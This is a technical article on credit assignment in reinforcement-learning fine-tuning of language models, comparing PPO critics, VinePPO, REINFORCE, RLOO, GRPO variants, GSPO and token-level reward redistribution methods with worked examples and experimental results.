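This critic did well on the usual measure of training, with predictions that accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards. A critic can probably do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, but credit assignment requires it to tell good steps from bad ones within the same solution.

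### Replacing the critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, drops the critic and uses sampled continuations during training as well. To save time, it samples only nine, and only between reasoning steps. All the tokens in a step share one advantage, which is the estimated value after the step minus the value before it. VinePPO uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the policy on them.

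In an example about the capital of Australia, with one token per step, seven of nine continuations from "The capital is" might give Canberra and two Sydney, for an average score of 0.56. All nine continuations from "The capital is Sydney" score −1, so "Sydney" gets an advantage of −1.56 without a learned critic. But this method is also noisy. If only six of the nine continuations from "The capital" had given Canberra, the average there would be 0.33, and "is" would get an advantage of 0.22 by chance.

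Despite that noise, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems, and the gap was larger on the harder set. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that PPO's credit assignment was limiting its accuracy. The researchers had tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which favoured PPO. Going from one continuation to three and then nine improved VinePPO's accuracy each time.

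Sampling makes each round of training up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to two times slower for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, and reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. It also saved memory because it has no critic, which takes up 112 gigabytes during training for a 7-billion-parameter model.

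Restarting from text doesn't exactly reproduce the state the software was in when it first generated that text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites evidence that this can add noise to estimates of token credit, and recommends measuring the noise by repeating identical restarts. In RLHF, restarting would also require the reward model to score every continuation.

### Why a copy of the reward model makes a poor critic

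InstructGPT started the critic as a copy of the reward model, and this became common practice. The choice seems natural because both networks read text and output a number, but Huang and colleagues' printout showed that a reward model's outputs before the end of an answer are poor indicators of the answer's quality.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens when PPO treats such outputs as predictions. Suppose that at the start of training the critic predicts −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1 before the five tokens of the Sydney answer. These figures are invented, but they rise towards the end as a reward model's outputs tend to. With λ at 0.95, the advantages are 1.85, 1.43, 0.98, 0.50 and 0. The answer is wrong and scored −1, yet PPO would raise the probability of "Sydney", and that of "The" even more strongly, because the rising predictions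 make the answer seem to improve as it goes on.

The researchers, who work at ByteDance, saw this pattern when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The earlier a token came in a solution, the higher its advantage tended to be. They argue that this made the policy favour short answers. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so short solutions earned nothing extra. Solutions still shrank sharply at the start of training, and accuracy fell too. Plain PPO ended up solving 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

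They first tried training the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, had it write answers, and trained the critic to predict the final rewards. The critic's error dropped quickly at first, then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast part as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slow part as it learning which tokens help. A hundred steps of this pretraining worked better than 50, and also better than 150, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit by then. After pretraining, solutions no longer collapsed in length.

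The other repair concerned λ. With λ at 0.95, an error loses 5% of its weight for each token it travels back, and after 100 tokens only 0.6% is left. This is a problem for the critic as well as the policy, because PPO normally uses the same λ to build the critic's training targets. The targets for the early part of a long solution then come almost entirely from the critic's own later predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the targets are wrong too, and the actual reward does little to correct them.

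Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it always learned from the actual final reward. They tried several values for the policy. With both repairs, the model solved 41.3% of the AIME problems when the policy's λ was 0.95 and 41.9% when it was 0.99. It solved only 29.4% when the policy's λ was also 1, presumably because the advantages were too noisy. A method without a critic solved 35.8%, so the critic helped in this experiment, but only with the right settings.

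Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on these repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × length in tokens)

For 400 tokens this gives the usual 0.95, and for 10,000 tokens it gives 0.998. Blame therefore reaches back over a number of tokens roughly proportional to the length of the answer.

The full system reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5% for plain PPO. The team then removed one component at a time. Without critic pretraining, training collapsed much as plain PPO had, and the score was 11%. The score was 33% without separate values of λ and 45% without the length formula. *VAPO* also beat DAPO, a method without a critic that had scored 50%. That comparison is weaker evidence about the critic, because *VAPO* made other changes, such as extra imitation of its own correct answers.

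It is hard to know how much these faults affected InstructGPT. Its answers could be at most about 1,000 tokens long, while solutions to hard maths problems can run to tens of thousands. But its critic started from a reward model, and even in an answer of a few hundred tokens, a λ of 0.95 removes most of the final score's direct effect on the early tokens.

### Critics that predict changes

Better results on maths problems don't show that a repaired critic assigns credit to the right tokens. A critic that only predicts how hard a problem is can still help, because it makes the updates for successes on easy problems smaller. To assign credit within an answer, the critic's predictions must also rise and fall with the chance of success as the answer is generated.

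Wang and colleagues tested this in *TPPO*. They estimated the chance of success at several points in each solution by sampling continuations, and checked whether a standard PPO critic predicted the direction of each change. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first check and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose slightly.

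A standard critic predicts the value of each unfinished text separately, so small errors in two neighbouring predictions can hide the change between them. TPPO's critic instead outputs a number for the change at each token and adds these numbers up. This works because of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the reward is either 1 or 0, the value of an unfinished text is its chance of success, and each new token changes the odds of success by a simple ratio:

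new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

Suppose a solution has a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1. If the next token is four times as common in failing solutions as in successful ones, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance. Taking logarithms turns multiplication of the odds into addition, so the critic can keep a running total and convert it back into a probability. The critic still trains only on final outcomes and needs no extra sampling.

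On a set of reasoning benchmarks, policies trained with this critic beat standard PPO by 7.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The critic itself improved much less. In a controlled test with a frozen policy, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. For changes that stood out from the sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%.

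Small improvements may add up over thousands of tokens, which could explain the better policies. But even this critic was wrong about the direction of change almost half the time. Unlike critic pretraining, TPPO's formula also requires a reward with only two values, so it would need changes to work with the continuous scores of an RLHF reward model.

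## REINFORCE and RLOO: treating the whole answer as one action

PPO relies on a critic to divide the score among the tokens, and good critics are hard to train. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF doesn't need a critic. PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Their alternative removes the critic and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

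Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that a complete answer can count as a single action, which is the bandit formulation, because generating text differs from playing a game in two ways. When a policy adds a token, the result is entirely predictable, while the result of a player's move may not be. The reward model also gives no score until the answer is complete, while a game may award points along the way.

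Cai (2025) notes in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that machine translation researchers treated a whole translated sentence as one action before large language models existed. Cai also derives the gradient token by token and gets the same result, provided that the reward applies to the complete answer. The two formulations therefore give the same average update, but they differ in what a trainer can subtract from the reward to make individual updates less noisy.

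### One weight for every token

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the policy gradient with a baseline, b, subtracted from the reward:

E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole answer.

Suppose every answer scores between 5 and 6. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled answer more probable, even if it scored only 5. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 from the score causes the update to make below-average answers less probable.

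Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because probabilities always add up to 1. Cai gives the proof, which for whole answers is one line:

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers, and b can come outside it only if it doesn't depend on the answer.

As in the plain policy gradient, every token's update gets the same weight, which is now R − b. If the policy has drifted from the reference model only at "Canberra", PPO applies the KL penalty at that token, while REINFORCE subtracts it from the reward for the whole answer, which lowers the weight for all five tokens.

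The simplest baseline is the average reward so far in training. It needs no extra model, but it ignores differences between prompts, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt may beat the average while an excellent answer to a hard one falls below it.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, has the policy write k answers to each prompt. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others:

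advantage of answer i = R(yᵢ) − (sum of the other answers' rewards) / (k − 1)

Lambert explains that the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased because the baseline leaves out the answer's own reward and is therefore independent of that answer. The drawback is the time it takes to generate several answers.

### Four answers about Canberra

Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia's capital four times. Three answers are "The capital is Canberra .", with a reward of +1 each, and one is "The capital is Sydney .", with a reward of −1. For each Canberra answer, the other three rewards average (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. For the Sydney answer, the other three rewards average 1, so its advantage is −2.

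Here are the weights on each token, before division by the number of answers:

| Token | From the three Canberra answers | From the Sydney answer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", "capital" and "is", each | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | −2 | 0 |
| "Canberra" | 2 | | 2 |
| "Sydney" | | −2 | −2 |
| Full stop after "Canberra" | 2 | | 2 |
| Full stop after "Sydney" | | −2 | −2 |

The pushes on the shared opening can also cancel with the plain policy gradient. Here they cancel within one group of answers because the four advantages add up to zero, so comparing several answers handles part of the credit assignment.

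The two full stops still get credit and blame they don't deserve, but the effect is small because the policy already gives them a probability close to 1. An update pushes a chosen token's logit, the raw number behind its probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. If the full stop has a probability of 0.99, the push is 1% of its weight. For "Sydney", at 0.25, it is 75%. Undeserved credit therefore matters most at tokens where the policy spread its probability over several options, any of which would have been fine.

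Even that credit averages out. Sometimes the policy will write a comma after "Sydney", the comma will get the same negative advantage, and the updates to the two punctuation marks will balance. But this takes many samples, and small groups are noisy. If the policy chooses Canberra three times in four, only 42% of groups will have the three-to-one split in the example. In 32% of groups all four answers will be Canberra, every advantage will be zero, and the policy will learn nothing from the prompt.

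The updates to the opening tokens cancel exactly only if all four answers come from the current policy and every token has equal weight, regardless of answer length. Suppose the Sydney answer were ten tokens long and the software averaged the updates within each answer. Each opening token would get 3 × (2/3) / 5 = 0.4 from the five-token Canberra answers but only −2 / 10 = −0.2 from the Sydney answer. The net update of 0.2 would raise the probability of the opening even though it made no difference.

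The example also leaves out the KL penalty. RLOO includes the penalty in each answer's reward, which would change the advantages, but they would still add up to zero, as leave-one-out advantages always do.

### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues first tested PPO's components on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They trained it with λ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, where a lower λ makes PPO rely more on the critic's intermediate predictions. Reward was highest with λ at 1 and fell with each reduction. They take this to mean that noise was already low, so relying on the critic added errors for little benefit. A poor critic, like those in the maths experiments of Kazemnejad and colleagues, would produce much the same result.

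Clipping, PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, was active less than 5% of the time on average. Removing it, and then the probability ratio as well, did no harm and may have helped slightly. But these runs made only two updates per batch, compared with InstructGPT's eight, so the policy had fewer chances to move away from the one that generated the answers.

With λ set to 1 and no clipping or ratio, PPO reduces to what the paper calls the vanilla policy gradient. This method still uses a critic to predict a separate baseline at each token. Replacing those predictions with the running average of rewards gives REINFORCE with a baseline, which treats the whole answer as one action.

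The main experiments compared these methods on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues and on the Anthropic dialogues. The base model was Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, for both datasets, and Llama for a second set of runs on the dialogues. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won:

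| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogues (Pythia) | Dialogues (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

In the table, the vanilla policy gradient leads PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points, and REINFORCE with a baseline leads it by 3.1 to 23.3 points. These ranges don't quite match the paper's headline claim that the "most basic" policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%.

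The largest gap, in the Llama runs, is the least convincing. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful answer, which puts very short answers at a disadvantage. This PPO run may have gone wrong. The team also tried three learning rates for RLOO but two for PPO. The smaller leads on the Pythia models are better evidence that PPO's extra components weren't helping.

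Comparing REINFORCE with the vanilla policy gradient is the best way to test whether evaluating unfinished answers helps. Both weight tokens by the final reward, but only the vanilla policy gradient subtracts a critic's prediction for each unfinished answer. REINFORCE did better by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points and did not require training a critic. On the Llama dialogues, its rewards also varied 27% less from answer to answer.

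The critic was therefore unnecessary in these experiments. They didn't test whether accurate token-level credit would help, because none of the methods had any, but VinePPO's results on maths problems suggest that it can. RLOO's further gains came from a better baseline for each prompt, with no information about individual tokens.

As Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't check GPT-4's choices against human judgements. They also didn't study over-optimisation.

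### Why the noise stayed manageable

REINFORCE had a reputation for being too noisy for language tasks, where tens of thousands of tokens are possible at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that earlier failures came from training weak or randomly initialised models. RLHF starts from a model that already writes well and usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

They measured this on their fine-tuned Llama model, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the model gave about 60% of the probability to its most likely choice and over 90% to its top 16. This concentration helps because, under the 1 − p rule, an update barely changes the probability of a token the policy is already nearly certain of, even if the token's credit is wrong. As a result, relatively few tokens contribute much noise.

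But their answers were short. Even RLOO's averaged about 60 tokens in the dialogues, and the models had a context of only 512 tokens for supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. In a longer answer, one reward covers a larger number of uncertain choices. A strong starting model reduces the noise from each token but doesn't stop it from accumulating.

### GRPO, and how length distorts equal credit

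A close relative of RLOO became popular for training models to reason. DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and later used it for the reasoning model R1. It also compares several answers to the same prompt, but it subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

advantage of answer i = (R(yᵢ) − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

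In the Canberra example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each Canberra answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the Sydney answer gets −1.73. These also add up to zero, and every token in an answer gets the same one. (This uses Cai's formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer gives 0.5 and −1.5.)

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are 0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives RLOO's 2/3 and −2. Lambert shows that for a group of G answers, this factor is always G / (G − 1), which in practice acts like a change in learning rate. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term for each token instead of including it in the reward.

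*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a second version of GRPO in which each reasoning step has its own reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. Most of the later corrections have been to the version with one reward per answer.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found two biases in GRPO. One comes from averaging the update over the tokens in each answer. With an advantage of −1.73, each token of a five-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.35, while each token of a fifty-token wrong answer gets −0.035. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. For correct answers, the same averaging favours shorter ones.

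DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias probably contributed to this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports them with an experiment on a simpler method similar to GRPO, in which training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

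Liu and colleagues found that several popular open-source versions of PPO do the same averaging as GRPO, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where all blocks of text have the same length, so the averaging does no harm.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") corrects this by dividing every answer's total by the same constant, such as the maximum length. A token then has the same weight in a short answer as in a long one. If the Sydney answer runs to ten tokens, the updates to the shared opening cancel again. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. In experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors.

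DAPO, another variant of GRPO, instead averages over all the tokens in the batch. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries for language models now use this kind of average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

### Does dividing by the spread help or hurt?

The second bias that Liu and colleagues describe affects how much the policy learns from each question. If four of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the updates. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples them. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would have without the division.

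This isn't clearly a fault. Lambert points out that a question with one correct answer in eight may be the most useful kind for training the policy, and Dr. GRPO reduces the influence of such questions.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tests the effect in a simulation of 6,000 maths problems, with starting difficulties from a real dataset. Over 150 steps, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%. It also improved relatively faster on the hardest problems than Dr. GRPO did. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one couldn't interfere with learning another, as it can in a neural network.

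### One probability ratio for the whole answer

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but the tokens' updates can differ when training uses a batch for several steps. GRPO then weights each token's update by its own probability ratio, as PPO does, and clipping blocks the update for some tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this makes training unstable. The ratio is meant to correct for using answers from an older policy. Such a correction works by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so the ratio mostly adds noise. They propose that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Since the reward applies to the whole answer, their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

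s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/n)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the answer and n is the number of tokens. Suppose an update has raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.75 to 0.9 and changed nothing else. GRPO's ratio is 1.2 for "Canberra" and 1 for the other tokens. GSPO's ratio is the fifth root of 1.2, about 1.04, for all five tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, the same change at one token would give a ratio of about 1.0002. GSPO therefore needs very tight clipping limits. Zheng and colleagues clipped an answer when its ratio fell more than 0.0003 below 1 or rose more than 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

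Alibaba's Qwen team tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many internal networks, called experts. After a single update, the model used about 10% different experts for the same answer, which made token probabilities change sharply. GRPO could train the model properly only if the new policy reused the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO didn't need this workaround, and with the same computing power it got better results than GRPO on maths and programming tests, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens.

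The new ratio may not have been responsible. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests GSPO's whole-answer clipping on the same kind of model, with and without the ratio as a weight. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO helps mainly because its clipping keeps or drops each answer as a whole.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that weighting tokens equally with a single ratio obscures differences between them, and that GSPO's tight limits can slow learning. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the whole-answer ratio but allows a different advantage at each token. They suggest it for conversations with several turns, where a single advantage may be too coarse.

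### When equal credit stops being enough

Equal credit works best when an answer contains few important decisions and the policy can write many answers to the same prompt. Length alone doesn't rule it out. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, it works reasonably well for reasoning in a single answer of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems averaged about 23,000 tokens.

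The problem is much bigger, according to the survey, for agents, which are language models that use tools or act in a software environment over many turns. A task may take from 10 to more than 100 turns and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and fails, equal credit penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the bad call. By the survey's rough calculation, with 100 turns and a reward for success or failure, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. The survey also cites experiments in which agents trained with one reward per task fell into repetitive behaviour.

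*HISPO* (2026) raises a similar objection to GSPO, which treats a long reasoning solution as one unit, and proposes dividing the solution into segments. Some researchers still give every token equal credit when training agents. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training on long agent tasks because it finds token-level ratios too unstable. It argues that GSPO is steadier than GRPO, but GRPO also gives every token the same advantage, so the comparison leaves open whether finer credit would train better agents.

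## Attention-based credit and reward redistribution: splitting one score among tokens

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model could detect edits of a few words, so its calculations must contain information about which words matter. Equal credit ignores that information, and a PPO critic has to learn it again from final scores. Several methods try to extract it directly. They keep an existing reward model, collect no new labels, and turn each answer's score into separate rewards for its tokens. (Related methods take token rewards from a model trained with DPO, or divide the score among sentences first.)

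### Following the reward model's attention

Most reward models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's hidden state using a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1. A reward model computes its score from the last token's hidden state, so the attention weights for that token show how much it drew on each part of the answer.

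Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split the score in proportion to these weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), uses the last layer and rescales the weights so that those on the answer's own tokens add up to 1. With α for the weight on a token and r for the score:

reward at token t = m · αₜ · r, plus (1 − m) · r if t is the last token

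The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score to split. Suppose m is 1 and the reward model's attention to the five tokens of "The capital is Sydney ." is 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.3. The score of −1 becomes −0.05, −0.1, −0.05, −0.5 and −0.3. Every share has the same sign as the score because attention weights can't be negative, so ABC can't reward a good sentence in a bad answer. ABC takes almost no extra compute because the reward model computes its attention anyway. However, the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens.

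Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a version that gives every token an equal share of the score. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task and policy | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

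On the film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. This test favours ABC because the reward came from a sentiment classifier, and a few words often decide whether a review is positive. ABC's small lead on summaries is within the margin of error. On dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered.

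Spreading the score may help simply because rewards arrive sooner. With λ at the usual 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has almost no direct effect on a token's advantage. When the researchers required longer film reviews, of up to 160 tokens, ordinary PPO became unstable, while every method that spread the reward stayed stable. However, they hadn't searched widely for settings that might have made ordinary PPO stable.

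On AlpacaEval 2, the ABC dialogue model's answers beat those of the ordinary PPO model 69% of the time. The comparison left out the equal-shares model, so it doesn't show how much the attention weights contributed.

High attention also doesn't mean that a token caused the score. Earlier layers have already moved information between tokens, so the hidden state at the full stop may encode that the city is wrong. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a film review in which ABC assigned much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it. This split is nearly the same as leaving the whole score at the end.

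### Crediting the change in score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's linear head at every token and credit each token with the change in the output:

reward at token t = r(x, y₁ … yₜ) − r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the reward model scores the growing Sydney answer like this:

| | Empty answer | The | capital | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
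| RED reward | | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

"Sydney" gets nearly all the blame, and "capital" gets a little credit even though the answer is bad. The rewards add up to −1 because the intermediate scores cancel out. This takes very little extra compute, as a single run of the reward model already produces a hidden state for every token. RED trains nothing new, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes it as training a probe on the hidden states.

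If the empty answer scored 0.3 instead of 0, the rewards would add up to −1.3. The total for every other answer to that prompt would also drop by 0.3, so the differences between totals wouldn't change.

Li and colleagues tested RED on Nectar, a dataset of questions with answers ranked by GPT-4. GPT-4 also compared the trained policies with the supervised models they started from:

| Base model | Method | Average reward | Wins | Losses |
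|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| | PPO with ABC | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| | PPO with ABC | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED earned a higher reward with all three models, but only the oldest clearly improved in GPT-4's judgement. With Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, RED increased wins and losses by about the same amount. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in these experiments, which conflicts with Chan and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't reflect how the reward model computes its score.

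Another test added random noise to RED's token rewards, about as large as the normal variation within an answer, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO. This shows that the method tolerates random errors, which average out over many answers. Errors would not average out if the reward model always misjudged the same kind of unfinished text.

### Why the best policy stays the same

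A policy's average reward is the same under every split that preserves each answer's total, so the choice among these splits doesn't change which policy is best. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the split.

Potential-based reward shaping, the operation that turned one split of the Canberra answer's score into another, also works with a discount factor γ. With a number Φ, the potential, for every state, the general formula is:

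new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In RED, which is an example, the potential Φ is the reward model's score for the unfinished text and is set to 0 once the answer is complete.

RED therefore can't raise the best reward that a policy could reach. It can only help training reach it faster or more steadily, or keep training from settling on something worse. With a perfect critic, RED wouldn't help at all, because Li and colleagues prove that the advantages would stay the same. In the running example, where the policy writes Canberra three times in four, a perfect critic for ordinary PPO predicts 0.5 before "Sydney" and −1 after it. With λ at 0, the advantage of "Sydney" is −1.5. Under RED, "Sydney" itself gets a reward of −1.0, and the correct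 predictions of the remaining reward are 0.4 before it and −0.1 after it. The advantage is still −1.0 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −1.5.

The two methods differ when the critic is poor. If it predicts 0 everywhere and λ is 0, ordinary PPO penalizes only the full stop, while RED gives "Sydney" a penalty of −1.0.

RED's token rewards are exactly the δ values that PPO would compute if the reward model served as its critic. Yuan and colleagues found that a copy of a reward model made a poor critic, and RED's rewards can contain the same errors. If the outputs before the end marker are nearly all negative, as in Huang and colleagues' models, RED could give the end marker a large reward just for finishing a mediocre summary. The critic would have to learn to cancel out this reward.

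Chan and colleagues present ABC as potential-based shaping too, but the theorem doesn't directly cover it. ABC's potential depends on the final score and the final attention weights, which depend on tokens the policy hasn't written yet. The simpler argument about totals still applies because ABC's shares add up to the original score.

That argument concerns which policy is best, but doesn't guarantee that PPO will find it. PPO's advantage for a token counts only the rewards at that token and later. If all the reward model's attention were on "The", ABC would give −1 to "The" and 0 to "Sydney". The Canberra answer would still have the higher total, but PPO would learn nothing from that about which city to write. Keeping part of the score at the end preserves some signal about the city. RED avoids the problem because each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token.

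### Averaging over combinations

RED adds tokens in the order in which the policy wrote them. Cao and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to average over every possible order. The players in their method, SCAR, are pieces of the answer, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value v(S) of a set of pieces S is the reward model's score when only those pieces are present and blanks fill the gaps. With N pieces:

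credit of piece i = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset of the other pieces, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the pieces in that subset come before piece i.

The Sydney answer can be split into "The capital is" and "Sydney .". Suppose the first piece alone scores 0.1, the second alone scores −0.6, and both together score −1. Adding "The capital is" first changes the score from 0 to 0.1, and adding it second changes the score from −0.6 to −1. Its credit is the average of these two changes, 0.1 and −0.4, which is −0.15. The credit of "Sydney ." is the average of −0.6 and −1.1, or −0.85. RED would give the two pieces 0.1 and −1.1.

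Shapley values always add up to the whole score, and a piece that never changes the score gets nothing. But a piece can get blame even if it was a good choice. "The capital is" gets some blame because it makes "Sydney" more clearly wrong, though it's a good way to start. As with equal credit, good answers that start the same way have to offset this blame.

With 20 pieces, there are over a million combinations to score. Cao and colleagues reduce this number by arranging the pieces in a hierarchy and treating distant groups as single blocks, an approximation called Owen values. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of pieces. They also use larger pieces for longer answers and put each piece's credit on its last token.

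All the methods compared used PPO, and the results are averages over five runs. SCAR raised the average test reward from 6.86 with ordinary PPO to 9.27 on film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 on summaries, and from 6.93 to 7.31 on dialogue. Splitting the score equally gave 7.73, 1.68 and 6.17, so it did worse than ordinary PPO on dialogue, unlike in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. In one film review, SCAR gave "moving" a credit of 4.0, "powerful" 2.2, and words in the phrase "disturbing to sit through" negative credit.

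Language models acting as judges chose SCAR's summaries over those of ordinary PPO 61.2% of the time and over those of ABC 60.3% of the time. For dialogue, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. SCAR requires extra computation. On summaries, it gained less reward per hour of computing than ABC when it used single tokens, but more than the other methods when it used phrases. That last comparison used one run of each method.

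### Using the reward model's gradients

Blanking out each token in turn takes one run of the reward model per token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate all the effects at once with a gradient. Each token enters the reward model as a list of numbers, e, called its embedding. The gradient indicates how the score would respond to small changes in those numbers, so the effect of having the token instead of an uninformative null token is approximately:

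effect of token i ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e_null)

Here ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to the token's embedding. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. Computing it for all the tokens takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), was designed for maths and uses a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. It therefore starts with finer information than an ordinary whole-answer score. It gives each token the score of its step plus a bonus:

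reward of token i = step score × (1 + 0.5 × token i's share of the effects)

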